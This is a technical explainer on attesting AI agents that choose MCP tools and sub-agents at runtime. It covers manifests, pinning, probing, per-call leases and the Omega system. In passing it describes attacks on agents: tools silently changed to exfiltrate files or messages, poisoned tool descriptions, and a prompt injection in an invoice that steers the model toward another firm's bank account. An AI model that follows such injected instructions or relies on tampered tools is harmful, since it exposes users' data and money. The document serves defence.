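# Attesting AI agents that choose their tools and sub-agents at runtime

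## What attestation proves and why runtime choice strains it

In remote attestation, one machine gives another signed evidence of the hardware and software it is running. A hospital, for instance, might refuse to send health records to a computer until that computer has shown that it runs the expected software. Attestation works best when someone can list the expected software in advance. In an AI agent, a language model decides step by step what to do next and which outside software to call, so part of that list does not exist until the agent is running.

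The usual vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), written by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues and published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. It defines roles but no data format or protocol. The attester is the machine that produces evidence, the verifier checks it, and the relying party acts on the result. One computer can hold more than one role, and the verifier and relying party often share a machine.

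### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose a company wants an agent, running on a rented cloud server, to check its suppliers' invoices. The company's own data service holds the invoices and the suppliers' bank details, and should release them only to a machine running the agent program that the company's staff have reviewed. The cloud server is the attester, the data service is the relying party, and a checking service that the company trusts is the verifier.

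The server has a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the host cannot read or change. The host includes the cloud operator's system software, which on an ordinary server could read everything the agent handles. Intel's SGX is a TEE that protects selected parts of an application, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, *When Agents Handle Secrets*, 2026).

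When the agent program starts, the hardware computes a cryptographic hash of it, a short value of fixed length called the measurement. Changing a single byte of the program gives a different value, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second program with the same one. Birkholz and colleagues separate the environment that takes measurements from the environment it measures, because a program that could write its own report could also forge it.

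Next the verifier sends a nonce, a random number the server could not have predicted. The hardware signs the measurement and the nonce together, using a key that the agent program cannot access. This signed statement is the evidence. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the key with a certificate.

The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with a reference value, which is a measurement it already accepts. Here, the reference value is the hash that the company's engineers recorded after building the reviewed program themselves. The simplest test is whether the measurement equals one value, but the architecture also allows a verifier to check whether it belongs to a set of values. The verifier then issues an attestation result. The data service, which does not trust the server by default, applies its own rule to that result and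 releases the invoices.

RFC 9334 describes two routes for these messages. In the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the data service, which forwards it to the verifier. In the passport model, the server gets the result from the verifier itself and can show it to several relying parties. This avoids repeated checks, but the result gets older as the server reuses it.

### How much the result proves

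The data service now has good grounds to believe that a genuine TEE loaded exactly the program the company reviewed. If a dishonest cloud operator had swapped in another program, the hash would have been different. This guarantee is strong, but it covers only which program was loaded. Trust in the program itself still depends on the review, and if the reviewers missed a bug, the program with the bug will still match.

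The nonce is also easy to over-read. It dates the signature and leaves the age of the measurement open. In the simplest check that Birkholz and colleagues give, the verifier requires

time of result − time nonce sent < threshold.

Suppose the agent started at 06:00, the verifier sends its nonce at 09:00:00 and issues its result at 09:00:02, and the threshold is ten seconds. Two seconds is under ten, so the evidence counts as fresh. The hash inside it still describes what the hardware loaded three hours earlier. To bound the age of the measurement, the verifier has to add the interval between measuring and signing:

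(time of result − time nonce sent) + (time of signing − time of measuring) < threshold.

Here the sum is about three hours, so the check fails. The verifier also has to trust the attester to report the second interval correctly. An old measurement does little harm for a program that cannot change once loaded, but it matters much more for anything the agent can swap while it runs. No threshold removes all uncertainty, since the attester's state can change immediately after it produces the evidence.

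A workload identity is a credential that a running process receives after a check of its properties. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that this credential proves a process is trusted but doesn't guarantee what it will do next. The gap between identity and behaviour is fairly small for conventional software, because a reviewer can tell from the code which other programs it will call. A language model, however, can give different outputs for identical inputs, so the reviewer of an agent program can read the code that offers tools to the model but can't tell from it what the model will choose.

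### How an agent finds tools and other agents

Agents commonly reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a server offers one or more tools that might query a database, call a web service or do a calculation. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes how the agent program sends the server a `tools/list` request and the server returns the tools currently available to that caller, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema for its inputs. The model selects a tool from this list, the agent program sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments, and the result goes back to the model.

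Then the model chooses again. It may call the same tool with new arguments, call a different tool, or stop. Errors can also lead to calls that nobody planned. If a server rejects a date because it is in the past, for example, the model can correct the date and retry. The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled" for this reason, but recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call.

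Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, handles delegation from one agent to another. An agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. According to Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), a client usually fetches the card from a fixed path on the agent's web domain, but can also get one from a registry or its own configuration. The card lists the agent's skills, which other agents read when deciding where to send a task. A2A's *Agent Discovery* describes registries that can be a single team's catalogue or a public marketplace, so the pool of candidates may have no fixed boundary.

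After the handover, the first agent sees a task identifier, a series of states such as "working" or "completed", and whatever the task produces. A2A treats the second agent as opaque, so its model, memory, plan and tools stay hidden. The second agent may well call MCP servers of its own.

Agents can locate tools and one another after start-up. The IETF's draft *AI Agent Discovery* (2026) describes discovery that can happen before a task, for example by reading a local file, or during the task, by querying a source when a need arises.

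### The invoice-checking run

The company's agent has a catalogue of 40 tools. The company accepts three versions of each, or 120 tool versions in all. In one run, the agent makes 12 calls across 4 of the tools and starts 2 sub-agents. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts or calls to do part of its task.

Suppose five calls go to a tool that extracts text from scanned invoices, four to a purchase-order lookup, two to a bank-account checker and one to a currency converter. One sub-agent looks into the tax treatment of an unusual item, and the other searches earlier invoices for duplicates. The agent calls the currency converter only because one supplier billed in Swiss francs, and it starts the tax sub-agent only because the purchase-order lookup returned a category the model did not recognise.

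When the data service releases the invoices at 09:00, the model has not read any of them. The evidence correctly describes the agent program, but it doesn't list the four tools or the two sub-agents because they have not been chosen yet. If the company had written the whole catalogue into the program, the measurement would cover the catalogue too. The verifier would then know all 40 names, but not which four tools the agent would use, in which versions, or what code would run when it called them.

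Attestation already handles some choices of software. In one RFC 9334 example, a bootloader (the small program that starts an operating system) may have several kernels to choose from. The machine's read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the kernel it has picked before starting it, and the final evidence covers both. A verifier can accept the choice because an intact bootloader made it. This works only because the bootloader chooses before the evidence is sent, and because the kernel loads on the same machine, where the bootloader can hash it. The invoice agent chooses after the evidence is sent, and its tools often run on someone else's server.

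A large network router is closer to the agent's situation because it has several separate units. Birkholz and colleagues describe a main unit that collects evidence from all the others and passes it to the verifier. Every unit in the router can produce evidence, and the main unit can reach all of them over internal links. But an agent that calls an unfamiliar tool can't count on the tool being able to produce evidence, or on having an internal link to it.

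### Three gaps in the start-up report

An **unknown component** is a tool, model or sub-agent that the verifier cannot identify at the time of the check. At 09:00, all four tools and both sub-agents in the invoice run are unknown components. The catalogue narrows the tools to 120 candidates, but it does not narrow down the tools that a sub-agent may pick for itself. These components are unknown because the check happens before the agent has chosen them, so a later check could in principle identify them.

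A **changed component** is one that has changed since the verifier identified it. MCP allows a server's tool list to change over time, and servers that support change notices should send them to subscribed clients. But the notices concern the list, and a server's operator can replace the code behind a tool without changing its name or schema. Clients may also keep a copy of the list, which stays valid for five minutes in the specification's example.

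Under the July 2026 release of MCP, each request now stands alone, and any instance of a server behind a load balancer can answer it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If the operator of the bank-account checker is halfway through an update, the invoice agent's first call could reach version 2 and its second call version 3. Even if the company accepts both versions, evidence about the machine that answered the first call does not describe the one that answered the second. Jiang and Wang (2025) point out in *Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication* that an agent's own model, tools and policies may also change while a connection stays open.

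A **component without evidence** runs on a machine that cannot attest, or whose operator has not set it up to do so. Checking later or more often does not close this gap. Forough and colleagues sketch a typical agent with its core, local memory and credentials inside one attested boundary and external tools outside it. MCP's tool definition has fields for a name, a description, schemas and a few optional extras, but none for a measurement. A2A hides the other agent's internals by design. If the bank-account checker runs on an ordinary server, the invoice agent can learn from an encrypted connection which domain it has reached, but nothing about the code that produced the answer. The same gap exists when another company hosts a model without attestation.

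A single tool can have all of these gaps. The bank-account checker might be unknown at 09:00, change between its two calls, and run on hardware that never signs anything. The gaps are still worth treating separately because a measure that closes one can leave the others open.

Engineers have three main responses. Per-call attestation produces or checks evidence each time the agent uses a component, rather than once at start-up. Policy attestation measures both the rules for which components the agent may use (the selection policy) and the program that enforces them (the gate). The Parma design for confidential containers measures its execution policy in a similar way. With an allowlist, the verifier or the gate checks the measurement of each component the agent picks against a set of acceptable measurements.

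## What can be measured when a tool, model or sub-agent is chosen

Per-call attestation, policy attestation and allowlists all need some measurement of the component the agent picks. How much the measurement covers depends on what the company can access. The company can hash every byte of a program it runs itself, but for a tool on another firm's server it may have only a name and a list of input fields.

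### What a hash covers for each kind of component

Local tool code is the easiest to measure. Suppose the currency converter is a small program that runs on the same server as the agent. The company can hash its source code, and any edit to that code changes the hash. But most programs also load libraries that other people maintain, and a hash of the program's own source doesn't cover them. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports three tools whose responses changed after a reinstall, although their version numbers stayed the same. The tools' development kit accepted two major versions of a validation library, which format error messages differently. A hash of the tools' own source would not have changed, so the company would have to hash the installed libraries as well to catch the difference.

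The company sees only what the operator of a closed or remote tool publishes. For such tools, *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes hashing the name, version and schema. A matching hash shows that the interface is the same, but not whether the program behind it has changed. The proposal doesn't mention the plain-language description that MCP passes to the model, so a company that hashed only those three fields could miss a change in the text the model reads when it picks a tool.

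Models with open weights come as files that anyone can download. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and the company can hash them like any other file. Fine-tuning changes the hash, but so does converting the file to another format, so a mismatch does not always mean the model behaves differently. The hash does not cover the instructions and settings that the agent program passes to the model.

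If the model runs behind another company's API, the weights stay with the provider. Zhou identifies such a model by three labels: provider, model identifier and version. In one test, the check rejected an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5 because its certificate listed Claude Sonnet 4. But the check still passes if the provider replaces the weights and keeps the labels.

Zhou suggests running recorded inputs through the declared model again and comparing the answers. This works well only for models whose answers change little between runs. Zhou sent 100 prompts to nine models several times each, with the temperature set to zero, and measured what share of characters matched position by position. Repeated answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 matched on 98.7% of characters on average, but those from Kimi K2.5 matched on only 16.9%. Answers from different providers' models matched on 11.4%, so a replay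 is barely enough to distinguish Kimi K2.5 from another model. If the replay uses the same API as the recording, both sets of answers come from the same provider, so comparing them may reveal a change of model in between but not a model that was mislabeled from the start.

The company knows the tax sub-agent mainly by its Agent Card. A hash of the card would change if someone edited the advertised skills or address, but not if someone changed the internals that A2A hides. Zhou proposes an optional extension to the card that contains the sub-agent's certificate and a hash of its tool list. This gives the company a hash to compare, but it still has to trust whoever signed the certificate, because it can't inspect the tools. Zhou also bars a sub-agent from holding broader permissions than its parent, which limits the damage if the signed list is wrong.

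### Zhou's manifest hash

A manifest is a list of an agent's components. In Zhou's version, each entry has four parts: the tool's identifier, its version, a hash of its code or published description, and its permissions. The issuer, which could be the company's security team, first puts the list into canonical form, meaning a fixed order and encoding, so that the same list always produces the same bytes. It then applies SHA-256, a standard hash function, and signs the result into the agent's certificate:

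H_cert = SHA-256(canonical({(identifier_i, version_i, hash_i, permissions_i)} for i = 1 to n)).

When the agent asks for access at time t, the checker computes the same hash over the tools that the agent has at that moment. Call this value H(t). The checker grants access only if

H(t) = H_cert.

Adding a tool, updating one or widening a permission changes H(t), and the agent then loses access until a person or organisation authorises the new list. The model's labels are in a separate field of the certificate. On an Apple M2 computer, Zhou measured 5.1 microseconds to compute H(t) for 10 tools and 51.6 for 100, so the invoice agent's 40 tools should take about 20 microseconds.

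The rule addresses what Zhou calls silent capability escalation, in which an agent gains tools while its credentials stay valid. In Zhou's example, an agent certified to generate code and run unit tests later adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Ordinary credentials still work because they identify the agent regardless of its tools, and the start-up measurement of the agent program doesn't change either.

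The rule depends on separating capabilities from context. A language model processes both tool definitions and user messages as tokens, which are small units of text, but they have different consequences for the program that runs the model. Tool definitions determine which actions are possible, and they change fairly rarely. The conversation, the agent's memory and the user's instructions influence which of those actions the model takes, and they change with every interaction. Zhou therefore hashes only the capabilities, so H(t) changes when a tool is added but not when another invoice arrives.

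The formula does not specify who compiles the list of current tools. In Zhou's algorithm, the checker receives a list and hashes it. If a compromised agent supplies that list, it can submit the certified list while using other tools. The comparison is only as reliable as the program that compiles the list, so the company would want the TEE to measure that program too.

Zhou also tested the rule in a pipeline of five agents with live model calls. The checks caught both an added tool and a tool with altered code, and raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs. Zhou designed both the attacks and the defence, so the tests are better evidence that the rule works as written than that it would stop a determined attacker.

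### The rule applied to the invoice run

Suppose the invoice agent's manifest lists only the tools in use. At 09:00 the list is empty. The first call to the text extractor adds an entry, which changes the hash and blocks the agent until someone approves the new list. The agent makes 12 calls to four tools during the run, and the first call to each tool needs approval. If the two sub-agents also count as components, the run needs six approvals. These requests come in the middle of the run, so either a person must be available to approve them or software must do it. If software approves them, its rules determine what the agent may use, and the manifest only records the outcome.

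Now suppose the manifest lists all 40 tools. The company approves it once, and its hash stays the same for the whole run whichever tools the agent calls, even if it calls none. The data service therefore needs a separate record to find out which tools the agent used. This is consistent with Zhou's separation, which treats the choice of a tool as context and records it in a signed log of interactions.

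The three accepted versions of each tool create a similar problem. If the manifest lists only one version of each tool, an update to the bank-account checker halfway through the run locks the agent out, even though the company accepts both versions. If it lists all 120 versions, the agent keeps its access, but the hash doesn't show which version ran. To avoid constant re-signing, Zhou suggests entries that accept a range of versions, such as any 2.x release of a search tool. Such an entry can't contain hashes of future releases, so the company would sign less often but lose some of its check on the code.

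Some tools are so broad that even a complete manifest reveals little. If one of the 40 tools runs scripts that the model writes, the agent can write its own currency converter and the manifest won't change. Zhou acknowledges that the manifest correctly lists the ability to execute code but doesn't show which code the agent will execute.

### When a tool changes after approval

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) gives the example of a wallpaper tool that a user approves. The provider later changes the tool so that it also searches the user's documents for financial files and uploads them. The name and version number stay the same, so the MCP client (the part of the agent program that talks to the server) doesn't ask for approval again. Clients typically don't fetch and check the complete definition before every use. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, also reports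 that clients don't alert users when a definition changes.

Approving a server can also mean approving tools it adds later, because the typical client offers the model every tool the server lists (Metere, 2026, *Attested Tool-Server Admission*). A malicious server could even show a harmless schema when the client asks for the list and replace it before the first call. Metere's company has a commercial interest in the problem because it ships software that restricts which tools an agent may reach, but the behaviour follows from how MCP works.

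The usual defence is pinning. The client stores a value when the company approves the tool, and compares it with the current value before each use. Which changes this catches depends on the value:

| What changes | Pinned hash of the definition | Pinned server address | Pinned hash of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description or schema | Caught | Missed | Caught if the text is part of the code |
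| Server address | Missed | Caught | Does not apply |
| Code of a local tool | Missed | Does not apply | Caught |
| Library that a local tool loads | Missed | Does not apply | Caught if the hash includes libraries |
| Code of a remote tool | Missed | Missed | The client has no code to hash |

In the wallpaper example, a pinned definition helps only if the provider edits the definition along with the program. If the upload feature appears only in the code, the definition hash still matches.

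In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) looked for changes of this kind in MCP's public registry, where developers publish servers under fixed names. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed what they advertised without changing their identifiers, mostly by rewriting their descriptions. Also, 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can tell a migration from a takeover. Pinning the address would at least alert the company to the move.

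These figures describe the servers' registry entries, not the tool definitions that a model reads. Kraishan found no tool definitions in the registry's 72,606 version records, because the registry does not store them. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) reports that 32.5% of its initial set of tools had changed by the latest version. Most of these changes are probably ordinary maintenance. Kraishan's scanner checked the code of 14,353 servers and found no overt instructions to the model hidden in tool descriptions, although it would have missed disguised ones. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, notes that nobody has measured how often a client should rescan live tools.

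A change in a tool's behaviour is harder to detect when its definition stays the same. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula et al., 2026) studies servers that behave well for a certain number of calls and then return false results in the correct format. Testing such a server before deployment reveals only the good behaviour. *TrustShiftProbe* also cites a real package, postmark-mcp, which had fifteen clean releases before an update began sending the messages it processed to an unauthorised address. A pinned hash of the package would have flagged the update as new code, but someone would still have had to read that code to find the problem.

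Chen and colleagues compare a tool's answers instead. When the company approves a tool, it records the answers to a set of test inputs, called probes. Before a later use, it sends a secret random selection of those probes and compares the new answers with the recorded ones, ignoring fields such as timestamps that change anyway. If a tool always gives the same answer to the same input, and new code changes its answers on a fraction φ of inputs, then m random probes reveal the change with probability

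1 − (1 − φ)^m.

With 64 probes, the chance of detecting a change that affects 5% of inputs is about 96%. Real tools can give slightly different answers each time, so the check needs some tolerance and can miss small changes. In one experiment, it missed a change to 5% of inputs on 14 of 22 local tools, even when it used every recorded probe. A stricter test caught such changes, but Chen and colleagues added it only after seeing these results.

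Chen and colleagues also sent identical probes to 59 real tools eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools returned different answers over that time, although their versions were pinned. Three were weather tools with new content, and three were the tools affected by the validation library. The last was a documentation recommender whose answers no longer matched the recorded ones at all by day 55. They found no evidence of malice in any of the seven. Probing therefore can't replace judgement, because some answers, such as a weather tool's, should change.

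In a test of an agent on 16 tasks, probing cut the number of tasks in which altered tools supplied wrong values from 15 to 9. The remaining errors came from two tools whose probes never triggered the changed behaviour. The agent succeeded at every task in both conditions by the benchmark's score, so a company that looked only at task success would not have noticed the wrong values.

A full check of one tool can take 512 calls, while the whole invoice run has only 12 calls. Each probe runs the tool, so Chen and colleagues limit the method to tools that only read data or that run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do no lasting harm. Probing would also miss a tool that returns correct answers while secretly copying the data elsewhere, as postmark-mcp did.

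### Two draft formats for agent measurements

The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is an IETF format for signed statements about a device or program. A token consists of named fields called claims. EAT has no claims specific to AI models or agents, but two drafts propose some. Both drafts are individual submissions to the IETF, not standards, and expire after at most six months unless renewed or replaced. The June 2025 version of Huang's draft has an expiry date in December 2025, and the February 2026 version of the draft by Messous and colleagues has an expiry date of 27 August 2026.

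Huang (2025), in *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, proposes eight claims. The central one, `agent_capabilities`, describes what an agent can do, with example values such as `web_access` and `code_exec`. Other claims cover policy constraints, a fingerprint of the model, endorsements from a certifying authority and the result of a live challenge. Much of the information in these claims consists of labels. Even the model fingerprint can be an identifier instead of a hash, and `web_access` would describe the invoice agent whether it had one web tool or thirty.

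In *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, Messous, Morand and Liu (2026) try to replace such abstract capabilities with claims that a verifier can check cryptographically. Their draft includes hashes of the model's weights, architecture and input policy. The token can also refer to a software bill of materials, which lists the libraries the agent depends on. For a model behind an API, the token contains an identifier that the verifier compares with a statement from the provider.

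Their draft is stronger than Huang's on models, but not much stronger on tools. Its `capabilities` claim is also plain text, and `allowed-apis` lists the addresses the agent may call without measuring the code behind them. A token for the invoice agent could therefore list 40 tool addresses, but it would have no dedicated claim for a tool's hash. Messous and colleagues mention tools and prompts as possible future additions.

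A signature on a claim shows who made it, but not that anyone measured anything. Huang requires signatures but not hardware to back them, and Messous and colleagues recommend a link to hardware only where it is available. They prefer that the TEE measure the model and report its hash, so that the agent does not attest to itself.

Both drafts allow tokens inside tokens. In an example from Messous and colleagues, a platform's token contains an entry for each of two agents, with the agents' models nested inside. Different owners can sign their own parts, and if one part fails the check, the verifier must reject the whole token unless the deployer's policy allows an exception. The company could describe both sub-agents this way if it knew about them when it issued the token. But the agent picks them after the data service has checked the token, so covering them requires new evidence during the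 run.

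## Attesting each call as it is made

Per-call attestation moves the check from start-up to the moment after the agent program chooses a tool and before it uses that tool. The idea predates AI agents. In 2005, Shi, Perrig and van Doorn described BIND, a system that measures code immediately before it runs and ties the data it produces to that measurement. In 2008, McCune and colleagues presented Flicker, which runs a small piece of code in isolation and can attest the code along with its inputs and outputs.

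### One attested call, step by step

Suppose the operator of the bank-account checker has moved it into a TEE, and the model in the invoice agent asks to check a supplier's account number. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ACLE-MCP*, propose a design for calls like this. Applied to the invoice run, it works as follows:

1. The agent program holds the model's request and works out its limits, including the tool, the operation and the permitted arguments.
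2. A verifier sends a nonce to the server that should handle the call.
3. The server's TEE returns evidence, which contains the nonce and a measurement of the tool program.
4. The verifier checks the signature, the nonce and the age of the evidence, and compares the measurement with the accepted versions. It then signs a result that has an expiry time.
5. An issuing service combines this result with the limits from step 1 into a lease, a short-lived permission for the call. The lease names the measured program, the permitted arguments and the key of the agent that may use it.
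6. A gate on the tool's side checks the lease immediately before the tool runs.
7. The tool runs and returns its answer. For calls with serious consequences, a receipt ties a hash of the answer to the request, the lease and the attestation result. If a required receipt is missing or doesn't match, the call fails.

The gate applies this rule:

call allowed ⇒ caller authorised ∧ program accepted and recently checked ∧ request within the lease's limits.

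Remote MCP servers commonly use OAuth, a standard that lets one program use a service on someone's behalf. OAuth covers only the first condition, because it shows that the agent may use the bank-account checker but not which program will answer the call.

If the evidence came from a server running version 2 of the bank-account checker but the call reaches a server running version 3, the gate in step 6 refuses the call. The lease names only one version, so the agent has to get a new lease even though the company accepts both.

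Ding and colleagues removed the checks one at a time to find out what each contributes, and ran 190 attacks against each weakened version. The complete design blocked all 190.

| Check removed | Attacks that succeeded | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the caller holds the right key | 20 | Replayed a token or copied a lease to another client |
| Limit on the age of the attestation result | 20 | Changed the program after the check or reused an old result |
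| Attestation of the tool program | 30 | Substituted or compromised the program |
| Limit on which other services the tool may use | 30 | Sent the request through an undeclared service |
| Receipts | 40 | Left out, forged or altered a receipt |

Removing each check let through the attacks it was built to stop. This supports the logic of the design, but Ding and colleagues wrote the attacks themselves, and most of their experiments used simulated evidence instead of evidence from real hardware.

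A second experiment with agent tasks gives less support to attestation itself. Checking the program only when the agent connected blocked none of six kinds of attack. A version without attestation, which checked the arguments and order of calls, blocked five. Most of the protection in that experiment therefore came from limits on the calls.

The design also assumes that the provider can't reach the tool without going through the gate. The company has to trust the provider on this, or ask for evidence about the gate too.

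### Per-call signatures without hardware

Some proposals use the word attestation for signatures made in ordinary software. In *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026), each server publishes a signed record with the tool's version, the time, and hashes of the tool's definition and dependencies. Before every call, the client verifies the signature, compares the definition with the approved one and checks that the version number has not decreased. An honest operator's record would reveal a library update like the one that changed three tools' answers in the tests by Chen and colleagues. But the operator signs the record, so a dishonest operator could run new code while publishing the old record.

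Metere checks less often. The agent program verifies a server's signed clearance before the first call, then allows only the tools on a fixed list for that server. If the invoice agent's four tools were on four servers, this would take four checks instead of 12. Metere would not catch a program that the operator replaced between the first call and the second.

Another design, AttestMCP, signs the call itself. The signature shows which client sent the call and that nobody altered it on the way. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), signing adds at most 0.1 milliseconds for arguments of up to 4,096 bytes, while a model typically takes 300 to 800 milliseconds to respond.

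A valid signature does not show that the user wanted the call. Suppose a supplier hides an instruction in an invoice for the model to look up another firm's bank account. This is a prompt injection, text that an attacker plants in data so that the model follows it as an instruction. The resulting call goes through the same client as any other and gets a valid signature. Hardware evidence has the same limit, because it would show only that the genuine bank-account checker answered, not who caused the query. Ding and colleagues exclude prompt injection from the attacks their design addresses.

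### Why the agent program does the checking

The data service needs assurance about the tools that will handle its invoices, but it is not involved in the exchanges between the agent and those tools. The agent could forward every tool's evidence to the data service and wait for a response, but the data service would then have to be available throughout the run and keep reference values for all 120 tool versions.

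It is usually simpler for the agent program to check the tools itself. At 09:00, the data service receives a measurement of that program, including the code that checks tools. If the company's reviewers have read this code, they know that the program refuses any tool whose measurement it doesn't recognise. The data service can then rely on the program as a delegated verifier, which checks evidence on someone else's behalf. In RFC 9334's bootloader example, a verifier that trusts the bootloader can likewise accept the kernel the bootloader picks.

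For this to work, the measurement must also cover the reference values, or at least the key that signs them. Otherwise someone could replace the reference values without changing the checking code. A bug in the checking code is more serious than a bug in one tool, because it affects every call the agent makes.

The language model is a poor choice of verifier. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) points out that a model computes the same way whether or not it runs in a TEE, so it can learn about its surroundings only from the text it receives. It might therefore accept a false claim that it is in a secure environment, or reject a true one. The same problem would arise if the model had to judge evidence about a tool, and a prompt injection could influence its judgement. Ordinary code gives the same result every time it verifies a given signature or compares the same two hashes.

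Delegation also helps with privacy. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026) notes that an outside verifier can see which machines someone checks and when. If the company used an outside verifier for each of the 12 calls, that verifier would learn which tools the agent used and how often. An agent program that does its own checking reveals none of this to a third party.

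### Omega's differential attestation

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine (a TEE that covers a whole virtual machine). In the paper's tests, starting an agent in its own confidential virtual machine took about 18 seconds. Omega starts an agent in about a tenth of a second, which matters for agents that start sub-agents during a task.

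The design uses three hardware privilege levels. A small program called the trusted monitor runs at the highest level. The platform software runs at the middle level, as does the orchestrator, which starts agents and checks their messages to tools and other agents. The agents and the language model run at the lowest level. Code at the lowest level can't read or change the memory of the levels above it, so a compromised agent can't tamper with the orchestrator.

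Omega's attestation is called differential because each report combines measurements Omega has already taken with measurements of what is new. The attestation has three phases.

The first phase starts the platform. The hardware measures the trusted monitor before the virtual machine launches. The monitor then loads the firmware, and the firmware loads the platform software. Omega records a measurement of each and compares it with a reference value stored inside the monitor. If a measurement doesn't match, the machine stops booting. The monitor is thus a delegated verifier too, and the hardware's measurement of the monitor covers these reference values. The platform also attests the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model and sets up an encrypted channel to it.

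In the second phase, the user attests the platform. The user sends a nonce, and the hardware signs a report that includes the nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of a public key that the platform has just created. The user checks these values and uses the public key to agree on a shared encryption key with the platform. Because the signed report contains a hash of the public key, an attacker can't substitute a different key without the user noticing. The user does this once and encrypts every later request with the shared key.

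The third phase covers each request. The user sends the request with a policy and a new nonce. The first time someone uses an application, Omega fetches its code, the model, the agent policy and any adapters (small files of extra weights that adjust a model). It measures them and stores the measurements in protected memory. When the agent finishes, Omega measures the user's input, the user's policy and the result. It puts these measurements in a report with the stored ones and the nonce, and returns the report with the result.

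Omega therefore issues one report per user request, after the work is complete. In the invoice run, that would be one report after all 12 calls. The company could reject the result if the report failed the check, but could not undo calls the agent had already made. Omega also checks each call against a policy before allowing it, but this policy check covers only the request and does not measure the tool.

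### What the proof establishes

Bodea and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs about security protocols. Tamarin's attacker controls the network and can read, change or drop any message. In the model, any number of users and Omega machines can run the protocol at the same time.

They proved two properties. The first is that if a user accepts the platform check in the second phase, then a genuine Omega machine holds the same shared key as the user, and the attacker does not know that key.

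The second concerns the report that comes with a result. Let r be the user's request, d the result, G the configuration of the Omega machine, and A the configuration that the request requires. A consists of the application, the model, the data and the agent policy. Leaving out the notation for time, the property is:

user accepts d for r from G, and r requires A ⇒ G computed d for r using A earlier, and the attacker knows neither r nor d.

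In the invoice run, this rules out an attacker who returns a result from a different model, or passes off yesterday's result as today's.

The proof assumes that the hardware makers' attestation works and that Omega has a secure connection to the registry that supplies its components. It covers only the protocol's design, so a programming error in Omega could still break the guarantee. It also models the second and third phases separately.

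Configuration A does not include remote tools. If the bank-account checker gave a false answer and the agent used it, the property would still hold, because a genuine Omega machine would have computed the result with the right application and model. The agent also sends account numbers to that tool, and the proof does not cover who could read them there.

### Omega's timings and the invoice run

Bodea and colleagues report that, averaged over 100 runs, attestation takes 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 seconds for the model, 1.6 seconds for the agent, and about 0.2 seconds for the user's input and the result. The model probably takes longest because the hash has to cover all its weights.

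Suppose the company wanted a separate report for each of the agent's 12 calls. Omega doesn't work this way, but its timings give an idea of the cost. If it repeated everything each time, attestation would take

12 × (8.3 + 15.6 + 1.6 + 0.2) ≈ 308 seconds.

If it measured the platform, model and agent once and added only the input and result of each call, it would take

(8.3 + 15.6 + 1.6) + 12 × 0.2 ≈ 28 seconds.

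This saves about 280 seconds, and the company would wait only about 0.2 seconds for each report after the first set of measurements. If the two sub-agents also ran inside Omega and used the same model, measuring them would add about 3 seconds. If one needed a different model, measuring that model could add about another 15 seconds. The 28 seconds do not include evidence from the four tools.

The published performance results are for an incomplete version of Omega. Bodea and colleagues evaluated a prototype that lacked the isolation between privilege levels, and they left out the trusted start-up of the first phase. They estimate that switching between levels would add 0.005% to 0.03% to the total time, based on how long one switch takes and how many an agent needs. This suggests the isolation would add little time, but nobody has yet shown the complete system working.

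The end-to-end timings also leave out the time spent on measurement. In those tests, Omega was 5% to 20% faster per step than a setup that gives each agent its own confidential virtual machine, and 36% slower on average than ordinary containers. A company comparing Omega with an unattested system would have to add the attestation times to that 36% slowdown.

### Remote tools in Omega

The paper is inconsistent about tools on other machines. In its threat model, external tools are untrusted until Omega has measured them and included them in the agent's attested identity. Its table of defences lists "tool attestation" against tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, and "MCP server attestation" against servers that impersonate others.

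The description of the protocol includes no such step. It lists measurements of the trusted monitor, GPU, platform software, orchestrator, agent code, models, adapters and user inputs, but no message requesting evidence from a remote tool. The timings don't include such a request either. The attack tests don't show whether Omega performs this step, because Bodea and colleagues left out tool poisoning, on the ground that Omega prevents it by design, and used mock tools for the other attacks.

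Omega may be able to measure tools that run inside its own virtual machine, but the paper gives no evidence that Omega attests tools that run elsewhere. If the company ran the invoice agent on Omega, it would have strong evidence about the agent and its model. For the remote bank-account checker, the company would still need something like the lease that Ding and colleagues propose, and the checker's operator would have to be willing to provide evidence.

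### Asking an agent for fresh evidence

The roles can also be reversed, with a tool or data service asking the agent for evidence. For agents that change while a connection stays open, Jiang and Wang set out two requirements in their draft of November 2025:

- Before a high-impact operation, the other party must be able to get fresh evidence about both the platform and the agent's current state. The evidence must be tied to the connection already in use.
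- Getting that evidence should not necessarily require a full new handshake, the exchange that sets up an encrypted connection under Transport Layer Security (TLS).

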